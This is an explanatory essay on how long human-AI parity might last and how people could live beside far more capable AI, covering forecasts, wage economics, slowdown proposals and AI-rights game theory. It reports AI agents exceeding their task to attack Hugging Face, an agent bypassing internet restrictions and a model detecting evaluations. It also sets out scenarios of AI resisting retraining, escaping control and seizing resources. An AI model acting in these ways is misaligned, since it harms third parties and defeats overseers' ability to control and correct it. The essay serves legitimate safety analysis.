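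Eighteen months is a short test, and anyone who habitually expects fast progress will do well in a period when progress is fast. Over a longer period, researchers have also moved some forecasts later. AI Impacts asked about 18 individual tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and for 15 of them the 2023 respondents expected a later date than the 2016 respondents had.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Measured progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027*, but the acceleration that METR attributes to AI is now about five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at everything moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 the following January. In August, before the sharp reversal in November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling had left them somewhat more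 confident. Greenblatt was also surprised because, according to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasters deserve credit for revising openly when evidence arrives, but a date that can move by seven years in ten months is a poor basis for planning.

The surveys and the models differ largely because they start from different assumptions. The modellers who expect an interval of about a year assume that AI will do all the research, that each improvement will make the next come faster, and that a shortage of compute for experiments won't stop this acceleration. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume only that human-level AI would exist, so their long intervals can reflect doubts about all of these assumptions. A respondent who thinks the explosion argument has a 50% chance of being right, and expects decades of slow progress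 if it is wrong, could reasonably give a 60% chance that the interval will last no more than 30 years. The median estimate of only a 10% chance within two years is harder to reconcile with giving the faster models substantial weight.

The models' estimates are also for the case where nobody intervenes. If governments or companies paused development at human level, the interval would last at least as long as the pause.

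## Whether humans and AI could live as equals for long

In much science fiction, people and machines of similar ability share a society for generations. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, calculates far faster than his crewmates but struggles with jokes and friendship. In Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, a robot outlives several generations of the family he once served and campaigns for the law to recognise him as human. Neither story includes a rapid succession of more capable models. Other engineers cannot reproduce Data's design, so no better android replaces him a year later.

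Some non-fiction also describes a similar future. The introduction for general readers, for example, imagined people working with AI as equals for fifty years. But AI companies now release a better model every few months. For people and AI to remain equals for fifty years, something would have to stop AI from improving or keep the improvements from ending that equality.

### Four ways of living together

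People and AI could share a society without being equals. A hospital that uses AI can illustrate four possible arrangements. Under parity, its AI systems and surgeons are about equally good, and each side catches some of the other's mistakes. Under human control, the AI plans operations better than any surgeon, but the managers can overrule it, retrain it or switch it off. Under shared law, AI systems might own and run the hospital, while courts and regulators hold them to the same rules as people. Under dependence, nobody on the staff could treat patients without the AI or explain its decisions, and patients do well only as long as it keeps serving them.

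| | Relative ability | Who has the last word | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity** | About equal | Neither side | One side pulls ahead |
| **Human control** | AI is abler | People | People can no longer check or correct the AI |
| **Shared law** | AI is abler | Courts and lawmakers | AI systems can evade the law or rewrite it |
| **Dependence** | AI is abler | AI systems, in practice | The AI stops meeting people's needs |

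A society could combine several of these. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast a mixture of shared law and dependence. He expected whole corporations to operate without human employees or investors. People would help write the laws that govern those corporations but otherwise live like comfortable retirees, perhaps very well but not as the robots' equals.

Parity is the only form of coexistence that requires people and AI to stay about equally capable. So the argument against lasting parity doesn't settle whether people could live with much more capable AI in one of the other ways.

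### Why parity may be a passing phase

If AI keeps improving after it reaches human level, while people's own abilities change much more slowly, the two will be roughly equal only for a time. If that time is far shorter than a human generation, most people who see parity begin will also see it end.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 1998 without assuming any further progress in software. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after its first upgrade. A few more upgrades would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities that works much faster. He also thought that each improvement in AI would bring large profits, so developers would have no natural stopping point.

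In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) concluded that the period of rough equality between humans and machines "will likely be brief". Assuming a more cautious doubling time of two years, he calculated that machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as people within fourteen years of matching them, since seven doublings multiply speed by 128. By 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he thought the step from human level to superintelligence might take days, because reaching human level looked harder.

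Hardware hasn't developed quite as these calculations assumed. Single processors stopped doubling in speed in the mid-2000s, and most later gains came from running many of them in parallel. An AI therefore doesn't automatically think twice as fast every two years. But more computing power still lets an AI's owner run more copies of it, and software has also improved, which Bostrom's 1998 calculation didn't depend on.

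Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement and social skills on the peaks. The water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within fifty years. In this picture, machines overtake humans at some abilities decades before others, so there is no period when the two are equal overall.

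Moravec's dates for robots also imply that any parity would be short. He expected a robot's computer to carry out 5 billion instructions a second in 2010, about enough for the mind of a lizard. For 2040 he expected a robot with human intelligence, which he estimated would need 100 trillion. That is a 20,000-fold increase in thirty years, or a doubling about every two years. At that rate, his robots would go from half the power of a human brain to twice its power in about four years.

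### How long two doublings last

If parity means that AI has between half and twice a person's ability, it lasts for two doublings of AI's ability. Parity would last eight months if ability doubled every four months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, and four years if it doubled every two years. For parity to last fifty years, ability would have to double only once every 25 years.

A more generous definition doesn't help as much as one might expect. If parity covers everything from 1/*k* of human ability to *k* times human ability, it lasts

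2 × log₂ *k* × doubling time.

| Doubling time | Half to twice human ability | A quarter to four times | A tenth to ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | 166 years |

Even if people still considered a system ten times as able as themselves an equal, parity would last fifty years only if AI's ability took about seven and a half years to double. The table also assumes a steady pace. If AI sped up progress by doing AI research, it would cross the upper half of the range faster than the lower half.

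It is much less clear what a doubling of ability means. Bostrom's calculation is about speed, and a mind that works twice as fast reaches the same ideas sooner without having better ones. A model whose time horizon grows from two hours to four can handle longer tasks, but that doesn't make it twice as intelligent. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can't be compared as ratios, so doubling doesn't apply to them.

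Equality is easier to define in chess, because ratings predict results. A program rated about 120 points above its opponent can expect to score twice as much. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so they took roughly five and a half years to go from scoring half as much as a given player to scoring twice as much. That is a noticeable part of a chess career, but only about a fifth of a human generation.

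For most other work, nobody knows the doubling time or even what to measure, so the arithmetic is a poor way to predict how many months parity will last. But it does show that for parity to last fifty years, progress would have to be 75 times slower than a four-month doubling, or about 12 times slower than the rate Moravec's dates imply.

### A plateau near human level

Humans and AI could remain equals if AI stopped improving at about the point where it matched people. In 2000, Bostrom thought AI research might run into diminishing returns, but he saw no clear way to predict whether it would.

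Human level would be an odd place for progress to stop. The size of the human brain reflects limits such as childbirth and the food available to our ancestors, which don't apply to a data centre. Chess and Go programs surpassed the best players without stalling at their level. Two things that could hold AI near human level are its reliance on human writing and the difficulty of judging superhuman work. Neither has kept AI at an ordinary human level in mathematics, where computers can check many proofs, but both may matter more in law, management or politics.

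Many sceptics expect current methods to level off below human level. That would delay parity without making it last any longer once it came.

Even if AI stopped improving, the number of AI systems could still increase. Suppose there are one million AI workers, each as capable as a person, and they never improve. If their number grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, there will be more than four billion of them after seven years, which is more than the number of people who now have jobs. A shortage of electricity or chip factories might well end this growth sooner. Still, every AI worker could remain an ordinary person's equal while people became a minority of the workforce, and eventually of the electorate if AI systems could vote.

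### Keeping up through enhancement

Ray Kurzweil expects people to improve along with AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecasts that people will merge with their machines, eventually through microscopic devices that connect the brain to outside computers. If everyone can add AI to their own mind, better AI will also make people more capable.

In a combination of human and machine, the biological part wouldn't keep improving. Suppose a person's brain and an attached machine each contribute one unit of ability at first, and the machine's contribution doubles every year. After ten years the machine contributes 1,024 units, and the brain accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. The combination has kept pace with AI because it is nearly all AI, so an employer could use the machine without the person and lose almost nothing.

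Enhancing people would also be slow. Researchers would have to test a brain implant on volunteers for years, and surgeons would have to fit it one patient at a time, while a developer can copy a new model to thousands of computers overnight. Genetic changes to embryos would take even longer, because the children would need about twenty years to grow up. If AI's capability doubled every two years, it would increase about a thousandfold in that time.

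Large enhancements to human abilities may also arrive only after AI has surpassed people. In 2003, Bostrom listed them among the benefits a superintelligence could bring, along with ways to copy human minds into computers. If he was right about the order, people would get the means to catch up from systems already far ahead of them.

A human mind copied into a computer (an upload) would have the best chance of keeping pace with AI. Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that an upload would at first work just like the original brain but could run much faster, and that someone might then improve its design. Uploads could also be copied as easily as other software. They might remain AI's equals for a long time, but people who kept their biological brains would then live alongside both uploads and AIs that were much more capable than they were.

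### Fast laboratories and slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, even if laboratories move much faster. Developers must first turn a new method into a reliable product. Firms must then adopt it and reorganise their work around it, and laws and professional habits must adjust. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines, not just replace the steam engine.

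AI adoption was still far from complete in 2026. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than eleven years to reach 90%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

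But part of the delay may have come from the limits of AI rather than from firms being slow to change. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2025 that the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of the projects in a collection of real remote work, which ranged from architecture to video game development. A firm had good reason to keep its designers that year. It might switch to AI much faster once AI could do nearly all such projects well.

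Slow change across a whole economy can also consist of sudden changes in particular trades. Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, points out that a technology often does little for an industry until it becomes useful enough to adopt, after which productivity rises quickly and soon levels off. He cites research that found this pattern with electricity and computerised machinery. Translators, for example, might work for two years beside AI that is about as good as they are and then lose most of their work, while builders notice no change. Society as a whole could therefore take decades to change, even if few people were AI's equals for that long.

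AI could also speed up its own adoption, because a company with no human employees, like the ones Moravec imagined, would have no staff to retrain. It would still need customers, permits and contracts, so laws could hold it back.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in fields such as medicine and the courts, where mistakes can do great harm and rules often require a person to decide. But they expect people to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI, which would leave humans in control of AI rather than as its equals. If laboratories had far more capable systems all along, people elsewhere might feel like AI's equals only until someone used those systems.

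### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Developers could also extend parity by slowing down or stopping. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that called for a moratorium on superintelligence. A year later, people inside the AI companies were raising similar worries.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. The signers want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).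 They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

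Amodei proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with rivals such as China. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, but he did not propose a halt and wrote that progress "will still seem fast."

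Several companies paused some of their work in 2026, usually for a few weeks. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity, reports that OpenAI stopped its largest training run after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause all other training involving tools for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

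*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic would take voluntarily. One is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic won't use it in research on making future models more capable. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, he calculates, the waiting periods would total 84 days. Even that probably overstates the delay, because people and older models can continue the research in the meantime. Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment and a small first step.

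Others also want Amodei to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and that governments should then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei, whom he quotes, considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic stays at the front of the race to try to set a good example, it also pushes its rivals to go faster.

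The governments whose support matters most were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's first essay, that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of governing AI.

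A slowdown would also have drawbacks. The podcast ChinaTalk discussed what an eighteen-month pause might mean for cancer cures, and one of its regular guests, the AI writer Nathan Lambert, argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. If he is right, a limit on its pace would be hard to define. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if someone will build superintelligence sooner or later, waiting doesn't remove the danger and leaves people to face other dangers without its help. He therefore favoured building it as soon as possible, but with great care.

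### A year or two, or decades

A company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Two AI companies might both prefer a joint pause to a race, but if only one pauses, the other can take its customers, so each has a strong reason to keep racing.

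80,000 Hours explains why this pressure will probably grow. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month, but a rival whose AI did all its research might make several months' progress in that time. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Rules that apply to every company would reduce the pressure. Governments could set checkpoints at which a company has to show that it can control a dangerous model before making it more capable. This requires reliable tests, but about half the time GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested. Governments could instead cap the compute used to train any one model, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap.

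By a rough calculation, a government freeze on computing power would slow AI progress by a little more than half, or by more if researchers also had fewer chips for experiments. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, including a threefold gain from better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at that rate during a freeze, effective compute would still triple every year, and its doubling time would go from about three and a half months to about seven and a half.

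Over decades, better algorithms would make a ban on large training runs very hard to enforce. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two in ten years. Research would surely slow under a worldwide halt, and the gains can't continue forever. But even if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same run would need about 1,700 chips after ten years and 30 after twenty. Inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres would eventually have to search ordinary offices. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century, so lasting restraint is possible, but enriching uranium hasn't become thousands of times easier in that time.

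Smith doubts that a slowdown would make much difference. In Noahpinion, he reckons that halving the pace of progress would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks frightened governments could slow AI down but not stop it. He quotes Vinge's 1993 argument that the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a ban only ensures someone else gets them first. Lifland sees the same competition as a reason for an international deal, because the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary.

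A slowdown doesn't necessarily make parity last longer either. Suppose companies stop developing AI for two years while it is still clearly below human level, then resume with a doubling time of four months. Parity begins two years later but still lasts eight months. It could even be shorter if companies accumulated chips during the pause. If a permanent speed limit cut the pace in half, parity would last 16 months. For parity to last fifty years, governments would have to keep AI close to human level that whole time, although each would be tempted to let its own systems go slightly further.

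Amodei and Lifland instead want time to learn how to make more powerful AI safe, which is a reason to slow down on the way to superintelligence but not to stay at human level permanently. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. Delaying superintelligence by an extra year or two looks ambitious but possible, while delaying it by decades would take a much stronger agreement than the leading governments have been willing to consider.

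### What arrival in stages provides

If AI reaches human level in stages, weaker systems can give people warning. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many journalists had dismissed talk of rogue AI as speculation, or as something seen only in artificial tests. The attack on Hugging Face changed their minds because OpenAI had actually failed to control its agents and another company had been harmed. If human-level AI had arrived in a single jump, the first such failure might have involved a far more capable system.

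Developers also get systems to practise on. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Companies and outside evaluators can also practise working together. METR's stay at Anthropic was an early trial of close outside inspection, and the dispute over its redacted report raised issues that later agreements would have to settle.

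Arrival in stages also gives institutions time to prepare, though they may be slow to use it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Over a similar period, a government could set up an inspectorate, train its staff and decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

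But none of these advantages keeps AI at human level. The gradual improvements that brought it there can take it further at the same pace. If AI's ability doubled every four months, and a legislature began work on a law for human-level AI the day it arrived and passed the law two years later, AI's ability would have doubled six times by then.

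## Whether humans could live beside far more capable AI

Once AI is far more capable than people, equality can no longer hold a shared society together. People would need other reasons to expect an income, safety and a say in public life. They might still have work worth paying for, or property that the law protects. Institutions might continue to depend on them, or AI systems might care what happens to them.

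### Why a better worker may hire a worse one

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI did every job better than they could. He relies on comparative advantage, the idea that workers should do whatever requires them to give up the least other work. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

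In Smith's main example, an AI using one unit of compute creates $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor creates only $200. The same unit of compute could create $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. To complete the example, suppose the human doctor could do $50 worth of engineering in that hour.

| Who sees the patient | Value of the medicine | Value of the engineering | Total |
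|---|---|---|---|
| The human doctor | $200 | $2,000 (by AI) | $2,200 |
| The AI | $1,000 | $50 (by the human) | $1,050 |

When compute is scarce, the human should see the patient so that the AI can do the engineering, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor. If there were a spare unit of compute, one AI could see the patient while another did the engineering.

Smith expects compute to stay scarce in this sense no matter how many chips the world makes, because a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for it. He adds that if average income reached $10 million a year, people would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

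When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he was describing a possibility. People keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Chips are such a limit because nobody needs them to stay alive, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed stables on expensive city land and people's time to care for them, and their numbers collapsed. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

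*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that would not hold in a world so different from today's. The example above, for instance, leaves out the cost of supervision. If an AI had to spend a fifth of a unit of compute checking the human doctor's work, it would give up $400 of engineering to gain $200 of medicine, so hiring her would lose money however little she charged.

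### The ceiling on wages

Even where hiring people makes sense, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have an AI do the same work. In Smith's example, the AI does five times as much medical work as the human, so a fifth of a unit of compute can replace an hour of her time. The most she can charge for that hour is the price of that compute.

| Price of one unit of compute | Cost of replacing an hour of her work | Most she can charge |
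|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200, all that her work is worth |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $250 | $50 | $50 |
| $25 | $5 | $5 |

A human doctor who charges $5 an hour still has a comparative advantage in medicine and may still find patients, but she may not be able to buy food.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this the centre of his reply to the argument from comparative advantage. The theory shows that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't show that the weaker side gains enough to live on. He supports his prediction with a standard formula for what an economy produces:

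output = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c

*L* is labour (including AI workers), *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *W* is land and anything else that investment can't increase, and *A* is the level of technology. The three exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *a* × output ÷ *L*.

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If AI increases the workforce a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by only 37%. The remaining loss comes from the fixed supply of land, and a 58% improvement in technology would make up for it.

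Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years after AI can do every job, but he doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each extra AI worker pushes wages down. In an economy of humans, starvation eventually stops that fall by shrinking the workforce. AI workers may need less energy than people, so wages could keep falling below what people need to survive.

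He puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, and calls both numbers guesses. They are hard to check, but his central point about comparative advantage is correct. Smith doesn't really dispute it, since he also warns that AI could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. The two differ mainly over whether limits on chips or government action are likely to keep AI from competing with people for necessities.

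### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask how wages would change on the way to full automation. Their model divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing each one requires. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises over time.

Early automation raises wages because the economy becomes more productive while people are still scarce. Later, but before machines can do everything, too many people compete for the few remaining tasks, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Investment pushes wages up by giving each person more equipment to work with. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

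In Korinek and Suh's model, long-run wages depend on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If human work includes enough tasks of ever greater difficulty, some always remain for people and wages can rise forever. If difficulty has a limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In both simulations, output grows about ten times as fast as under ordinary automation, and wages collapse. In another simulation, AI automates a great deal of work at once but leaves many hard tasks. Wages collapse, then recover after investment catches up.

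The case with a limit applies once AI has far surpassed people. Society could still reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines could do all the work. Slower automation would also help workers considerably, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

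Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough compute. He separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, from work that people value but growth doesn't need, which may include live performance and hospitality. AI eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on. People alone may continue to do some of the other work, because using scarce compute for it wouldn't be worthwhile.

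In his model, the wage for a skill ends up at or below the value of the compute that could replace it. Compute keeps growing while the human population doesn't, so workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero. A small share of a huge income can still be a good living, and wages can keep rising in the model if AI also speeds up science.

Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so an efficient economy must pay workers as a group at least that much. This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need farmland and electricity, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of land and energy. Barnett reaches a very different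 result largely because his model centres on a fixed resource.

The compute needed to replace a person also affects how soon the ceiling on wages matters. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21, so those computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But an AI worker may need far less compute than a brain, since the computers that train a model may be able to run thousands of copies of it, or even a million. A lower cost of running each copy would lower the ceiling.

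The effect on workers also depends on whether chips or software come first. If chips are the main thing in short supply, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. But if chips are plentiful and only software is missing, each new program can suddenly cut wages in a trade. The sudden arrival of human-level AI in a world full of data centres would be an extreme case of the second situation.

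Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other sources of income, including investments. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. It holds for people who own plenty of shares. Everyone else would need governments to tax the owners of AI or give everyone a stake, and either way people's income would depend on courts and governments continuing to protect their claims.

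### Hanson's case for shared law

Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether both sides live under a law they can accept. As long as machines are only somewhat more capable than people, good law lets the two trade and settle disputes peacefully, much as someone can buy bread without knowing what the baker most wants in life.

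He compared living in the later period, when machines are vastly more capable, to choosing a country for retirement. Retirees may have no skills their neighbours want, but they can live comfortably as long as the locals respect their property. If the machines keep peace among themselves with the same law that protects people's property, they have a reason to preserve it. In an enormously rich economy, even modest savings could support people well.

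Property law already protects many people who couldn't defend themselves by force, which supports Hanson's reason for optimism. But societies have also upheld the law among insiders while robbing outsiders. European settlers, for example, enforced contracts with one another while taking land from indigenous peoples. AI systems could do the same to humans if they all understood that their own property would remain protected. Hanson's argument is strongest if humans and AI systems own things together, borrow from each other and use the same courts, so that nobody can take human property without also threatening the property of powerful AI systems.

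### Salib and Goldstein's game

AI systems are currently property that can't itself own property, and their owners may retrain or delete them at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this arrangement would make conflict the rational choice for both sides once AI can plan and has goals that differ from people's. An AI company would want to replace such a system with a more obedient one, and the system could protect its goals only by escaping human control.

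The model is a two-player game between humans and the AI. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs only illustrate which outcomes each side prefers, and each cell lists the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
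| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

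Threatening an AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much on its own either. It would benefit the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would have little reason to trust them to keep respecting it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Both sides would gain, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract in which each side only promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because whichever side destroyed the other could destroy the court too.

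In their model, each side earns 3 from every exchange, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't remove the danger. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside mutual trade. If lifetime trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is at least 50% likely to trade. If it is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Large gains make peace much easier to keep, but each side still needs some evidence about what the other will do.

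Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, the groups were similar in ability and could not copy themselves. Partly for that reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. They think rights to reproduce freely, improve themselves and keep secrets would make the systems more dangerous.

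### When AI no longer gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein's argument mainly concerns AI that is roughly as powerful as humanity, though it could be considerably weaker or stronger. An AI that could win any conflict at no risk, and had nothing to gain from people, would have no selfish reason to keep trading with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI's best strategy would then be to seize human resources.

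They think this could take a very long time to happen, for the same reason Smith gives. An AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, for example, may prefer to pay people to maintain its computers, because every hour its chips spend controlling repair robots is an hour they don't spend on primes. But if the AI is limited by energy rather than chips, it would get more primes by taking the world's power supply for itself, leaving people without the energy they need to live.

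The supervision cost in the doctor example applies here too. An AI that can build cheap repair machines doesn't need human technicians, who get tired and make mistakes. It might still buy land or minerals from people instead of fighting over them, but it would lose that reason for peace once it had bought what it wanted.

Even the expectation that trade will end can lead to conflict. If both sides know which exchange will be the last, each has a reason to attack just before it. Knowing that, each has a reason to attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein's result therefore requires that neither side knows which exchange will be the last. This condition is harder to meet if AI will need people for only a short time. An AI that expects to stop needing people within a year would weigh only that year's gains from trade against everything it could win by attacking.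 People would face a similar temptation to attack while they still could.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most useful when AI is around human level, because it then gives humans and AI a reason to avoid a war that neither is sure to win. It could still help with vastly superior AI if laws and habits from the earlier period lasted, but the game itself would no longer give AI a reason to keep them.

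### How institutions could stop answering to people

People could also lose their influence over society even if AI never attacked them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern institutions serve people partly because they could barely function without human workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. This dependence makes people's choices matter when they vote, strike, change jobs or stop buying.

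Companies replace employees with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business. As wages shrink, people have less power as customers. A growing share of trade is between AI-run companies, which need chips and electricity more than food or housing.

AI could make a government less dependent on its workers. Suppose wages make up half of national income and provide half of tax revenue. If output grows tenfold while wages stay the same, both shares fall to 5%. A government that gets 95% of its money from the owners of AI has much less need to please workers. It can also replace officials, police and soldiers with AI, so it no longer has to worry that they might refuse an order. Countries funded by oil revenue show how a state can neglect its citizens when it doesn't depend on their work.

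Culture has always spread through human minds, so an idea that destroyed everyone who held it would eventually die out. Once AI systems write much of what people read and also talk to one another, ideas can spread because they suit the AI systems. People may come to prefer AI friends and advisers and accept the AI systems' view of what is normal.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Rich AI companies can influence the law and public opinion, and a public that relies on AI for its news may not object. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. Gradual arrival therefore does not protect people by itself. It may make the loss harder to notice, since each step looks like an ordinary business decision.

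*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes part of this account as a sequence of events in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Society would have to manage much of this risk after the technology had spread, by controlling its own use of AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

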